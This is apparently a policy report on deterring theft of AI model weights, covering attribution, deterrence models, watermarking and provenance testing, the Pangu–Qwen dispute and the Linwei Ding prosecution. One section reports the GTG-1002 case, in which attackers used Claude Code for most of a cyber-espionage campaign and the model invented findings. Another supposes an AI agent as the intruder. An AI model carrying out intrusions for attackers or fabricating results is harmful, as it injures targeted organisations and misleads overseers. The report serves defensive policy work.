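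The best evidence may be the hardest to publish, because a government that publishes an intercepted phone call, for example, loses the ability to intercept the next one. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts doubted the accusation until the FBI released more evidence. Rid and Buchanan recommend publishing more than intelligence agencies usually like, because details make the accusation more credible, let outsiders improve on it and help other companies protect themselves.

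Publicly identifying attackers can also impose a modest penalty without a court case, by disrupting their operations. After the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, the activity described in its report stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication.

Even after correctly identifying an intruder, a government may not know how to respond. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* argues that an attacker's culpability is hard to judge because cyber operations have several stages and purposes. For example, an intruder in a developer's training system might be preparing to copy a model or to tamper with it, and a government would probably want to respond more harshly to tampering.

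### A false flag in numbers

A false flag is a trace that an attacker plants to make someone else look guilty. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites this as a case of one attacker using another's reputation to hide its own role.

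Bayes' rule shows how much such a trick should change an investigator's mind. The probability that state A is guilty, given a trace that points to it, is

P(A | trace) = P(trace | A) × P(A) / P(trace)

Suppose an AI developer finds a tool that state A has used before. The investigator's initial estimates and the chances of finding this trace are invented:

| Suspect | Probability before the trace | Chance of the trace if nobody fakes it | Probability afterwards | Chance of the trace if B may fake it | Probability afterwards |
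|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50% | 60% | 97% | 60% | 76% |
| State B | 30% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 23% |
| Others | 20% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

If nobody fakes traces, finding the tool makes the investigator almost certain that state A was responsible. If state B would plant the tool in about 30% of its operations, A is still the most likely culprit, but there is roughly a one in four chance that someone else carried out the attack.

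More evidence of the same kind may not help. Suppose the investigator also finds comments in A's language, which A leaves in 60% of its operations. If B planted the tool, it probably plants the comments too, say 90% of the time. The probability that A is guilty then falls from 76% to 69%, because B leaves these comments more often when framing A than A does in its own operations.

Evidence helps if B would struggle to fake it. An intercepted conversation that is twenty times as likely if A is guilty would raise the probability of A's guilt from 69% to about 98%.

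### Hiding behind the usual suspect

Baliga and colleagues ask how attackers behave when they know that the victim can't be sure who attacked. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The victim then sees an imperfect signal, which may fail to show an attack, point to the wrong attacker or indicate an attack that never happened. The victim then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

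The victim wants to punish only the guilty. It retaliates against a suspect when

β > 1 − y

Here β is the victim's estimate of the probability that the suspect carried out the attack, and y is the benefit of retaliating as a fraction of the extra loss from hitting an innocent party. If y is a quarter, the victim has to be more than 75% sure of the suspect's guilt for retaliation to be worthwhile.

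When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more after any attack and suspects everyone else less. The others then run less risk of punishment, so they attack more too. Wolitzky told MIT News that if America's first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. Similarly, if everyone assumes that China is behind any theft of an American model, other states and rival companies are less likely to be punished for stealing one.

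Better detection can make this worse. In an example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the victim and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel and Saudi Arabia each get an opportunity to attack in a third of all rounds. Iran initially misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half the Saudi ones. The threat of retaliation makes Israel pass up a fifth of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia half. At those rates, an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with a probability of 76%, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

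Now suppose Iran begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Deterrence then collapses in four steps:

1. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity.
3. Because there are more Saudi attacks that look Israeli, an attack that looks Israeli is only 62% likely to be Israeli. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.
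4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

The chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%, although Iran now detects more attacks than before.

Even clearer evidence of who attacked can make attacks more likely. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An alarm that seems to come from North Korea but lacks this code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the model's example, the attacker's probability of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

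Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. They include reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making it harder to tell who was behind them. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise responding aggressively when the information is good and accepting that some attacks will go unanswered.

The model treats detection only as a trigger for retaliation, so it is a poor reason for an AI developer to detect less. A company that notices an intruder it can't identify can still cut off the transfer and save its weights. The model's warning about increasing detection applies more to governments that rely on punishment, since they gain little from many new alarms if they can't tell the suspects apart.

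### When naming the attacker pays

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer to say nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility in Syria, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such silence with a game in which one player decides whether to attack and the other then decides whether to blame the first player. Blame hurts only some attackers, and the victim may not know whether its attacker is one of them.

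Let v be the victim's estimate of the chance that blame would hurt the attacker. If it does, the victim gains g. If it doesn't, the accusation costs the victim C, for instance because it looks powerless or the attacker retaliates. Staying silent costs n. Blaming the attacker pays when vg − (1 − v)C is greater than −n, which means

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Suppose a successful accusation is worth $6 million to an AI developer, a failed one costs $10 million and silence costs $2 million. The company should name the attacker if it is more than 50% sure that blame would hurt the attacker. If customers know about the break-in and are demanding answers, silence might cost $6 million, and the threshold falls to 25%. If nobody else knows, silence may cost nothing, and the threshold rises to 62.5%.

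An AI developer has other reasons to keep quiet. An announcement may frighten customers and investors or invite lawsuits. Intruders also learn from it that someone is looking for them, and perhaps how the company found them. Most of the benefit goes to other companies, which learn what to look out for. A duty to report thefts would inform the government, and it would also give the company less to gain from refusing to discuss who did it, since the theft would already be known.

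Edwards and colleagues also work out when the risk of blame deters an attacker. An attacker that is vulnerable to blame holds back when it thinks the probability that the victim knows enough to blame it is above G/l, where G is its gain from the attack and l is its loss from being blamed. An attacker that would gain $50 million and lose $200 million holds back when it thinks that probability is above 25%. An attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks, however good the evidence. This may describe an anonymous gang in a country that protects it, or an intelligence service whose government ignores accusations.

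They conclude that victims rarely benefit from getting better at attribution. This seems too pessimistic, because their own threshold depends on what the attacker believes. An improvement can deter attackers only if they hear about it, but when they do, it can push their estimate above the 25% threshold. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, likewise find that a defender with imperfect attribution can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate.

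### Do valuable targets leave more evidence?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay is more optimistic, arguing in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution is more likely for attacks on high-value targets. Such targets tend to be complex and well guarded, so attackers must prepare for longer and take more steps, any of which could go wrong. Few organisations are capable of such an attack, which shortens the list of suspects. The victim and its government also have more reason to pay for a thorough investigation, whereas petty attacks remain anonymous largely because nobody thinks they are worth investigating.

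The more steps an attack takes, the more likely the intruder is to make a revealing mistake. If the chance of a revealing mistake is 2% at each step, the chance of making at least one is 18% over 10 steps and 87% over 100 steps.

Lindsay's argument applies better to the theft of well-guarded weights than to the theft of insights. Copying terabytes through a restricted connection takes a long time, whereas a valuable training method might fit into a few chat messages. Valuable targets also aren't always hard to breach, since Hacktron reached OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours.

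The argument also assumes that the victim recognises a serious attack. Rid and Buchanan note that companies and even government agencies may not investigate a break-in that caused no obvious damage. Copying a model does no visible damage, so a company that doesn't know what the intruder took could investigate a theft worth billions as if it were a minor one.

### Logs and planted files

To help identify an intruder, an AI developer can log who opened the weights, from which machine, and how much data left afterwards. Intruders may try to delete these logs, so the company should keep a copy on a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't alter. It also has to keep the logs for long enough, because a company that deletes them after three months can't reconstruct the beginning of a 14-month intrusion like SolarWinds.

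Logs work best against insiders, whose accounts belong to known people. They may show only a stolen password and a rented server when the intruder is an outsider. Planted files can reveal more. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Clifford Stoll describes how he caught an intruder at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. He filled a directory with invented documents about missile defence, which kept the intruder connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call to Hanover, West Germany. A man in Pittsburgh later wrote to the laboratory to ask for documents that existed only in the planted files. The letter suggested that the intruder was passing on what he found, and he turned out to be selling information to the Soviet KGB.

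An AI developer could plant a password that nobody has a reason to use, or a description of a training method that doesn't exist. If someone tries the password, the developer learns where the attempt came from. If the false method appears in a rival's research, the developer learns who may have received the stolen documents, though the rival could have got them through an intermediary.

The company can also give each employee a slightly different version of a sensitive document. Ten small differences with two options each produce 1,024 distinct versions, enough for every member of a large research team. The company can then trace a leaked copy to the person who received that version. That person may be innocent, because an intruder could have taken the file from their computer. Two thieves who compare their copies can also find and remove the differences. The differences have to be harmless,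 or the company will mislead its own researchers. A developer can find out who is using stolen weights by running tests on the suspect model.

Pooling intelligence can help with attribution as well as defence, because one developer may recognise a server address that another does not, and an intelligence agency may know who rents it. In *AI Security Priorities*, specialists also ranked shared incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness. Such plans could help attribution if they tell staff what to save before they clean up, since an engineer who wipes an infected machine to get it working again may destroy the only evidence of who the intruder was.

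### The GTG-1002 case

An AI developer sometimes sees more of an attacker's activity than the victims do. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made a few important decisions in each attack.

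Anthropic's evidence in the GTG-1002 case was unusual because it came from the company's own records of how the group had used its model. A victim normally sees only what happens on its own network, but Anthropic could see the instructions the attackers typed, the accounts they used and the whole list of targets. These records helped Anthropic close the accounts and warn the targets. Developers use similar records to trace accounts involved in distillation.

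Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little. Its report gave no server addresses or program fingerprints that other companies could search for, and it didn't explain how Anthropic had connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Anthropic also had to correct a claim that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands in total, often several per second. Some critics suspected the report was marketing, since it recommended AI as a defence against such attacks.

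The criticism is fair about the sponsor. Records of model use are strong evidence of what the accounts did, and the choice of targets suggests espionage rather than ordinary crime, but neither shows who gave the orders. Anthropic may have had other evidence that it couldn't reveal without helping the attackers, and that evidence could justify its confidence. Outsiders have to trust the company on this, though it has a commercial interest in the story. Anthropic could at least have published the technical traces, which would have let potential victims check their own networks.

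Attackers can avoid leaving this kind of evidence by running an open model on their own machines, where no developer records their prompts. Open models are only a few months behind the best closed models at hacking, so an attacker willing to wait loses little by switching.

### How AI changes the evidence

AI should make investigations faster. Rid and Buchanan list time and skilled staff among the main limits on attribution, and a language model can read millions of log entries, translate messages and compare code with earlier attacks. People still have to check the results. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented findings when the GTG-1002 attackers used it, and an investigator's model could also invent a link to an innocent suspect.

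The same AI tools weaken many of the clues that investigators use. A model can write fluently in the language of whichever country an attacker wants to blame, with fewer of the spelling mistakes that used to help identify attackers. It can rewrite malicious code for each attack, so that two break-ins by the same group no longer look alike. Unrelated groups that use the same model may also produce similar code. Working hours are a less useful clue too, because an AI agent doesn't need breaks.

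In the Bayesian example, state B is more likely to plant the tool if fakes are easier to make. If B plants it in 60% of its operations instead of 30%, an investigator who finds the tool can be only 62% sure that A is guilty. Evidence from outside the victim's network then becomes more important, because a language model can't easily fake a human source or a payment to a hacker. This favours governments with good intelligence services over companies that have only their own logs.

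AI agents can add another step to tracing an attack from the machine to the sponsor. An investigator who knows that the Hugging Face intruder was an OpenAI model, for example, still doesn't know whether anyone told it to attack.

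## Proving that a model was copied

A developer that never identifies the intruder may still recognise its stolen model, because a thief who puts the model to use gives outsiders a chance to examine it. They then have to show that the resemblance isn't a coincidence. Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | What the tester needs from the suspect model | What the owner has to do before the theft |
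|---|---|---|
| A mark in the weights | A copy of the weights | Add the mark |
| Secret prompts | Answers to questions | Train the model to give distinctive answers |
| Similar outputs | Answers to questions | Nothing, or record the order of the training data |
| Similar weights | A copy of the weights | Nothing |

A company that runs a stolen model on its own servers lets outsiders see only the model's answers. Testers can examine the weights only if the company publishes them, someone leaks them or a court orders the company to hand them over.

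### A mark in the weights

Brown and colleagues, who showed how compression could speed up a theft, also tested a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that identifies where a copy came from. The mark holds 128 bits, enough to record an exact time and a data centre or server. If a company marks every copy differently, investigators can tell from a stolen model which copy the thief took and which logs to read first.

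The method spreads each bit over many randomly chosen weights and changes each weight very slightly. If one bit covers a million weights, the paper's formula gives a change to each weight of 0.6% of the layer's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its weights vary. The owner knows which weights carry the bit and which way each one moved, so it can add up the changes, which total six times what random variation would typically produce. Extra bits let the owner correct errors and recover the whole message. An unmarked model would almost never contain a particular 128-bit message by chance, so false alarms are a minor worry if the owner can prove it chose the message before the theft.

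Marking a layer took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, once the weights and data were loaded. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the owner could still recover the message without errors.

These results come from a single layer, and 1.2 million tokens is very little training. Brown and colleagues used about 800 times as many to repair a compressed model. The experiment also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. It therefore shows only that the mark survives light adaptation by someone who isn't looking for it, which is still useful for a method that takes so few resources.

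### Secret prompts

An owner can also train a model to give distinctive answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. The usual measure is the fingerprint success rate, which *DNF* (2026) defines as the share of secret prompts that produce the expected answer.

Chain & Hash uses a cryptographic calculation to assign a secret answer to each question. This makes it hard for an owner to choose the answers after seeing the suspect model's output. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested the method with ten questions and 256 possible answers, using 192 training examples for each question. Two matching answers were enough to claim ownership.

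If an unrelated model picked at random from the 256 answers, it would match at least two about once in 1,500 tests. Requiring three matches would reduce this to about once in 140,000. But real models don't answer at random. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may give the same answer to a natural question because they share public knowledge. The secret answers must therefore be ones no other model would have a reason to give.

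Further training can erase some of the answers, but the owner needs only two of the ten. If each answer independently had a 70% chance of disappearing, at least two would survive 85% of the time. But the same training might erase all ten together. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) argues that a few isolated prompts are too fragile for this reason. It proposes spreading the owner's identity over many ordinary-looking answers that reveal a pattern only when taken together, and reports that the pattern survives further training, compression and merging with other models.

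### Similar outputs

An owner that planted no identifying mark in its model can still test whether a suspect model behaves more like its own than chance would explain. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test, which works through the interface that ordinary customers use. More than 90% of the pairs of models it flagged were related, and it found over 80% of the related pairs, even though some of the derived models had been trained much further.

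These figures are less reassuring when copies are rare. Suppose half the pairs in the test were related. A method that finds 80% of related pairs and is correct for 90% of the pairs it flags would wrongly flag about 9% of unrelated pairs. If an owner used it to screen 1,000 models, ten of which were copies, it would flag eight copies and about 88 unrelated models. Such a test can help an owner decide which models to investigate, but it is weak grounds for an accusation.

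A stronger test uses the order of the training data. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on late than to text they were trained on early. An owner that shuffled its data at random can therefore check whether the suspect model also gives the later texts higher probability. An independently trained model would match that order only by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on more than 40 models that other people had made by training open models further. In all but six cases, the p-value (the chance of a match at least this close if the models were independent) was on the order of one in 100 million or less. Because the test produces a p-value, the owner can set the false-alarm rate in advance.

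Testers also need to keep their questions secret. *Stemma* (2026), which studies tests where the suspect model returns only text, assumes that the model's provider may know the general method but not the particular questions. Since a provider can record every question, an owner may not be able to rely on the same ones twice.

### Similar weights

Weights allow more precise tests because they preserve traces of how training began. Developers start with random weights, which determine the order of a model's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, each unit tends to match the unit in the same position, whereas the matches are in random order if the models started independently. A rank correlation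 measures how closely the two orders agree and gives an exact p-value.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models and found all 69 related pairs. One of the derived models had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original model's training. To check for false alarms, they trained two models with the same design and data but different random starts and data orders, and the test correctly treated them as independent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the developer Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2.

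The exact p-values hold only for models of the same design, and someone who deliberately disguises the weights can defeat this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that tolerates changes in design and many disguises. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results behaved like ordinary p-values on 141 independent pairs and were almost zero for every related pair. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) instead compares properties of the weights that stay the same when someone rescales or reorders them.

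Testing can also be quick. The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. It identified the correct parent in all 13 cases and raised no false alarms in 107 difficult comparisons, although with that many comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, so it reports the evidence as inconclusive when it estimates a 50% to 90% probability that one model was derived from the other.

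Tests that compare models' weights can't detect distillation, because a distilled model is trained from its own random initial weights. Zhu and colleagues classify a distilled model as independent of the model whose outputs it was trained on.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), which means it is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them at a time. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had made the model by converting and retraining Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

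*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) looks at the attention matrices, the weights a model uses to relate words to one another. It calculates the standard deviation of each of the four types of matrix in every layer, which gives each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. The test statistic is the correlation between two models' curves, where 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape.

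The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves in their feed-forward layers, another main part of a language model. Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known parents, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly made from an ordinary one. That model's curves stayed close to its parent's.

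There was also evidence in the code. Huawei's published files contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, and that Pangu was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei acknowledged using some open-source practices but said it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Reuse of open-source code would explain the copyright line, since a company can reuse another company's code without reusing its weights.

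The correlation is harder to explain, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Unrelated models scored 0.3 to 0.7, not around zero as they would if their curves had nothing in common. Since models tend to have similar curves anyway, a high correlation is less surprising. Some pairs within the Qwen family also scored as high as 0.9, only slightly below Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later included the same measure in a study of more than 110 pairs of models. The measure could not reliably distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. Models in a series share a design and a training process, so a high score may reflect similarities in these rather than copied weights. Huawei might have followed Alibaba's published methods closely enough to produce similar curves, though nobody has shown that it did.

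The measure did give high scores to models that really shared a base, with 0.999 or 1.000 for the nine such pairs that Chen and colleagues list. Pangu's 0.927 is well below that, but those models had gone through far less training than the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reports for Pangu. Yoon and colleagues conclude that even this much training failed to erase the traces of Qwen, but this assumes that Pangu was derived from Qwen, which is what they were trying to prove.

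The evidence was strong enough to justify an investigation, but not to settle whether the model was copied. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that the dispute took place in the press, without a neutral party able to repeat the analysis. Since both models' weights were public, a test that matches individual hidden units could have provided better evidence, because similar training methods might produce similar curves but wouldn't reproduce another model's random initial weights.

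The question was whether Huawei had falsely claimed to have trained its model from scratch. Because Qwen2.5-14B was free to download, even conclusive proof of copying would not have shown that anyone broke into Alibaba.

### What proof does to the thief's calculation

Proof of copying matters most when a company wants to sell a stolen model openly. Suppose an attack costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. The model would earn the company $500 million if it sold access to the public, but only $100 million if it kept the model for its own researchers. If nobody can prove the copying, the company's expected gain from the attack is $90 million.

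Now suppose that selling the model openly carries a 50% chance that the theft will be proved and punished. If the penalty is more than $800 million, the company is better off keeping the model hidden, and its expected gain from the attack falls to $10 million. The theft is still profitable, but doubling the cost of the attack would now eliminate the gain. A test can therefore help deter theft even if no one is ever caught, because it makes the most profitable use of the model too risky. For this reason, developers should announce that they mark their weights, without revealing how.

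An intelligence service that runs a stolen model on an isolated network avoids this problem, because outsiders can't query the model or inspect its weights, and the service doesn't need customers. Marks and tests therefore barely reduce the model's value to the service. They start to matter if the state passes the model to companies that sell it abroad, because those companies face the same risk as any other seller.

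A match also does not show who broke in. The company running the model may have hired the intruder, bought the files from a broker or received them from a government, and it may not have known they were stolen. A forensic watermark can narrow the search to one server and a period of time, but investigators still need logs and other evidence to identify the intruder. Proof of copying is more useful against the company that benefits, since a government can consider sanctions on that company without knowing who stole the files.

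## Prosecuting and sanctioning thieves

Once a government knows who stole a developer's files, or who is using them, it can prosecute the thief or sanction the companies that benefit. Its choice affects both the likelihood and size of the penalty an attacker can expect. A court can send a thief to prison, but only if the government has the defendant in custody and proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Sanctions require neither, but they mainly hurt people and companies with ties to the country that imposes them.

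### What the laws require

Most frontier developers are American, and the US government has five main legal tools against people who steal from them:

| Tool | What the government has to show | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Someone entered a computer, or a closed-off part of it, without permission and obtained information | Up to 5 years in prison for a first offence committed for profit |
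| Trade-secret theft | Someone knowingly took a trade secret to benefit anyone but its owner, knowing or intending that this would harm the owner | Up to 10 years and $250,000 per count |
| Economic espionage | Someone knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | Up to 15 years and $5 million per count |
| Executive Order 13694 | A foreigner took part in a cyberattack that seriously threatens US security or the economy, or knowingly used trade secrets from one | Frozen assets and a ban on dealings with Americans |
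| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) | A foreigner knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, or gave it significant support | For a company, at least five measures from a list of financial and trade restrictions |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is much better suited to prosecuting outsiders who break in than employees who misuse legitimate access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the act, because he had permission to use the database, whatever his motive. A researcher who copies weights that she has permission to open could use the same defence. The act does cover insiders who cause damage. According to the US Department of Justice, a judge gave Davis Lu four years in prison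 for running destructive code on his former employer's network.

Prosecutors can charge an insider with trade-secret theft even if the insider only copied files. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Prosecutors may therefore find it harder to convict a thief if the developer's security was careless. Unreleased weights and training methods should usually qualify as trade secrets, but openly published weights do not.

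Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015, authorizes sanctions for cyberattacks that come largely from outside the United States, so it is a poor fit for an employee who copies files in California. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) covers the theft of trade secrets by any method, but only thefts on or after 5 January 2023.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 has an offence similar to economic espionage, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Someone who steals a trade secret for a foreign power can be guilty if they ought reasonably to have known who they were working for. This is easier to prove than actual knowledge, but prosecutors still have to connect the theft to a state, which was the difficulty in the best-known American case about AI.

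### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied material from internal documents and uploaded it to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 pages contained trade secrets about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets concerned the machines that train and run models, not model weights.

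The Wire China reconstructs Ding's plans from the trial evidence. In the month of the first uploads, he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which then offered him a job as chief technology officer for about $14,000 a month. The two men sought $5 million to $8 million from investors, but the firms they approached declined. Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. He listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address that prosecutors say Ding controlled. In November 2023, he told an audience in Beijing that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

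Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and they questioned him. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Google received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing on 29 December, then checked his laptop's records and found hundreds more uploads. The FBI searched his home and took his passport eight days after the tip. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, according to The Cipher Brief.

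On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the espionage convictions stood for less than seven months.

The espionage counts failed because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from the following autumn. Judge Vince Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December, after those contacts, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented this download to the jury as a theft. On 20 August, he threw out the espionage counts and upheld the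 other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial. If so, the ruling is mainly a lesson in how to present such a case. Prosecutors will still have difficulty with any thief who takes the files first and looks for a government sponsor later.

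Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. In his August ruling he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The sentence may be a day short of a year because, under immigration law, a theft sentence of at least a year makes it much harder for a non-citizen to avoid deportation.

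Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press. Both appeals were pending in late October 2026.

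### The maximum, the sentence and the gain

Before the trial, news reports said that Ding faced up to 175 years in prison. This figure is the sum of the maximum prison terms for every count, seven at 10 years and seven at 15. His actual sentence was about 0.6% of that total.

| Possible punishment | Length |
|---|---|
| Maximum on all 14 counts | 175 years in prison |
| Maximum on the seven remaining counts | 70 years in prison |
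| Prosecutors' request | 70 months in prison |
| Judge's sentence | 12 months in prison, less a day |
| Probation office's recommendation | At most 6 months |
| Defence's request | 3 months of home confinement |

The requests and the recommendation come from Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. Prosecutors argued that only a severe sentence would deter others in Silicon Valley. The defence replied that the publicity and the damage to Ding's life were enough. Chhabria wanted a prison sentence partly to deter others, but the sentence he gave was much closer to the probation office's recommendation than to the prosecutors' request.

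Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, tie the punishment for theft largely to the victim's loss. Lawyers for Ding, the former Google engineer, argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the proper range was zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Judge Chhabria considered that range too lenient. The same argument could help someone who steals model weights, since the owner still has its own copy. Prosecutors would have to show what the owner lost or what the thief intended it to lose. Catching the thief before a rival has made much use of the model prevents harm, but it may also shorten the sentence because there is less loss to show.

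Ding's punishment was not unusually light. An engineer who took Broadcom's secrets to a Chinese start-up got eight months (US Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Anthony Levandowski, who stole secrets about self-driving cars from Google, got 18 months (US Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of the sentence. Stealing secrets with military uses can bring longer terms. An engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches got 46 months (US Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

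Ding's punishment may have been smaller than the gain he sought. MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for 7% of a start-up, which would value Zhisuan at about $4.3 million and the other 93% at about $4 million. If the stolen files accounted for a quarter of that $4 million, Ding stood to gain $1 million from them. If he would have paid $500,000 to avoid a year in prison, his formal penalty, including restitution, comes to about $690,000. Someone who considered only these two amounts would have gone ahead even if he was certain to be punished.

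The informal penalty could easily have been larger. Ding's lawyers told the court he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. If this costs him $150,000 a year for 20 years, the total penalty rises to about $3.7 million, and a 27% chance of punishment would have been enough to deter him. The dollar values of a year in prison and a lost career are guesses, but they suggest employees of AI developers have good reason to fear prosecution even when sentences are short.

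Fear of punishment makes insiders more expensive to recruit. Someone who saw a 30% chance of a $3.7 million penalty would want at least $1.1 million to take the risk. That could price out many criminal groups. A leading state service could still pay, since RAND estimates that such a service budgets up to $10 million for a standard operation.

These penalties depend on the thief being within reach of US authorities, and most foreign hackers never have to enter the United States. Ding lived in California, owned a house there and had a young child. If he had left for Beijing before the FBI arrived, he would probably have avoided prison, and a ruined reputation in Silicon Valley would have mattered less to him.

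### Charging people abroad

In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including US Steel and the nuclear firm Westinghouse. None is known to have stood trial. In March 2018, prosecutors charged nine Iranians from the Mabna Institute, a company that hacked for hire, and in August 2026 they charged eight more. The defendants allegedly broke into about 8,000 professors' email accounts and stole more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property. Much of the work was for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. None of the 17 is in US custody, according to Help Net Security's *US charges 17 Iranian hackers over 31-terabyte academic data theft* (2026).

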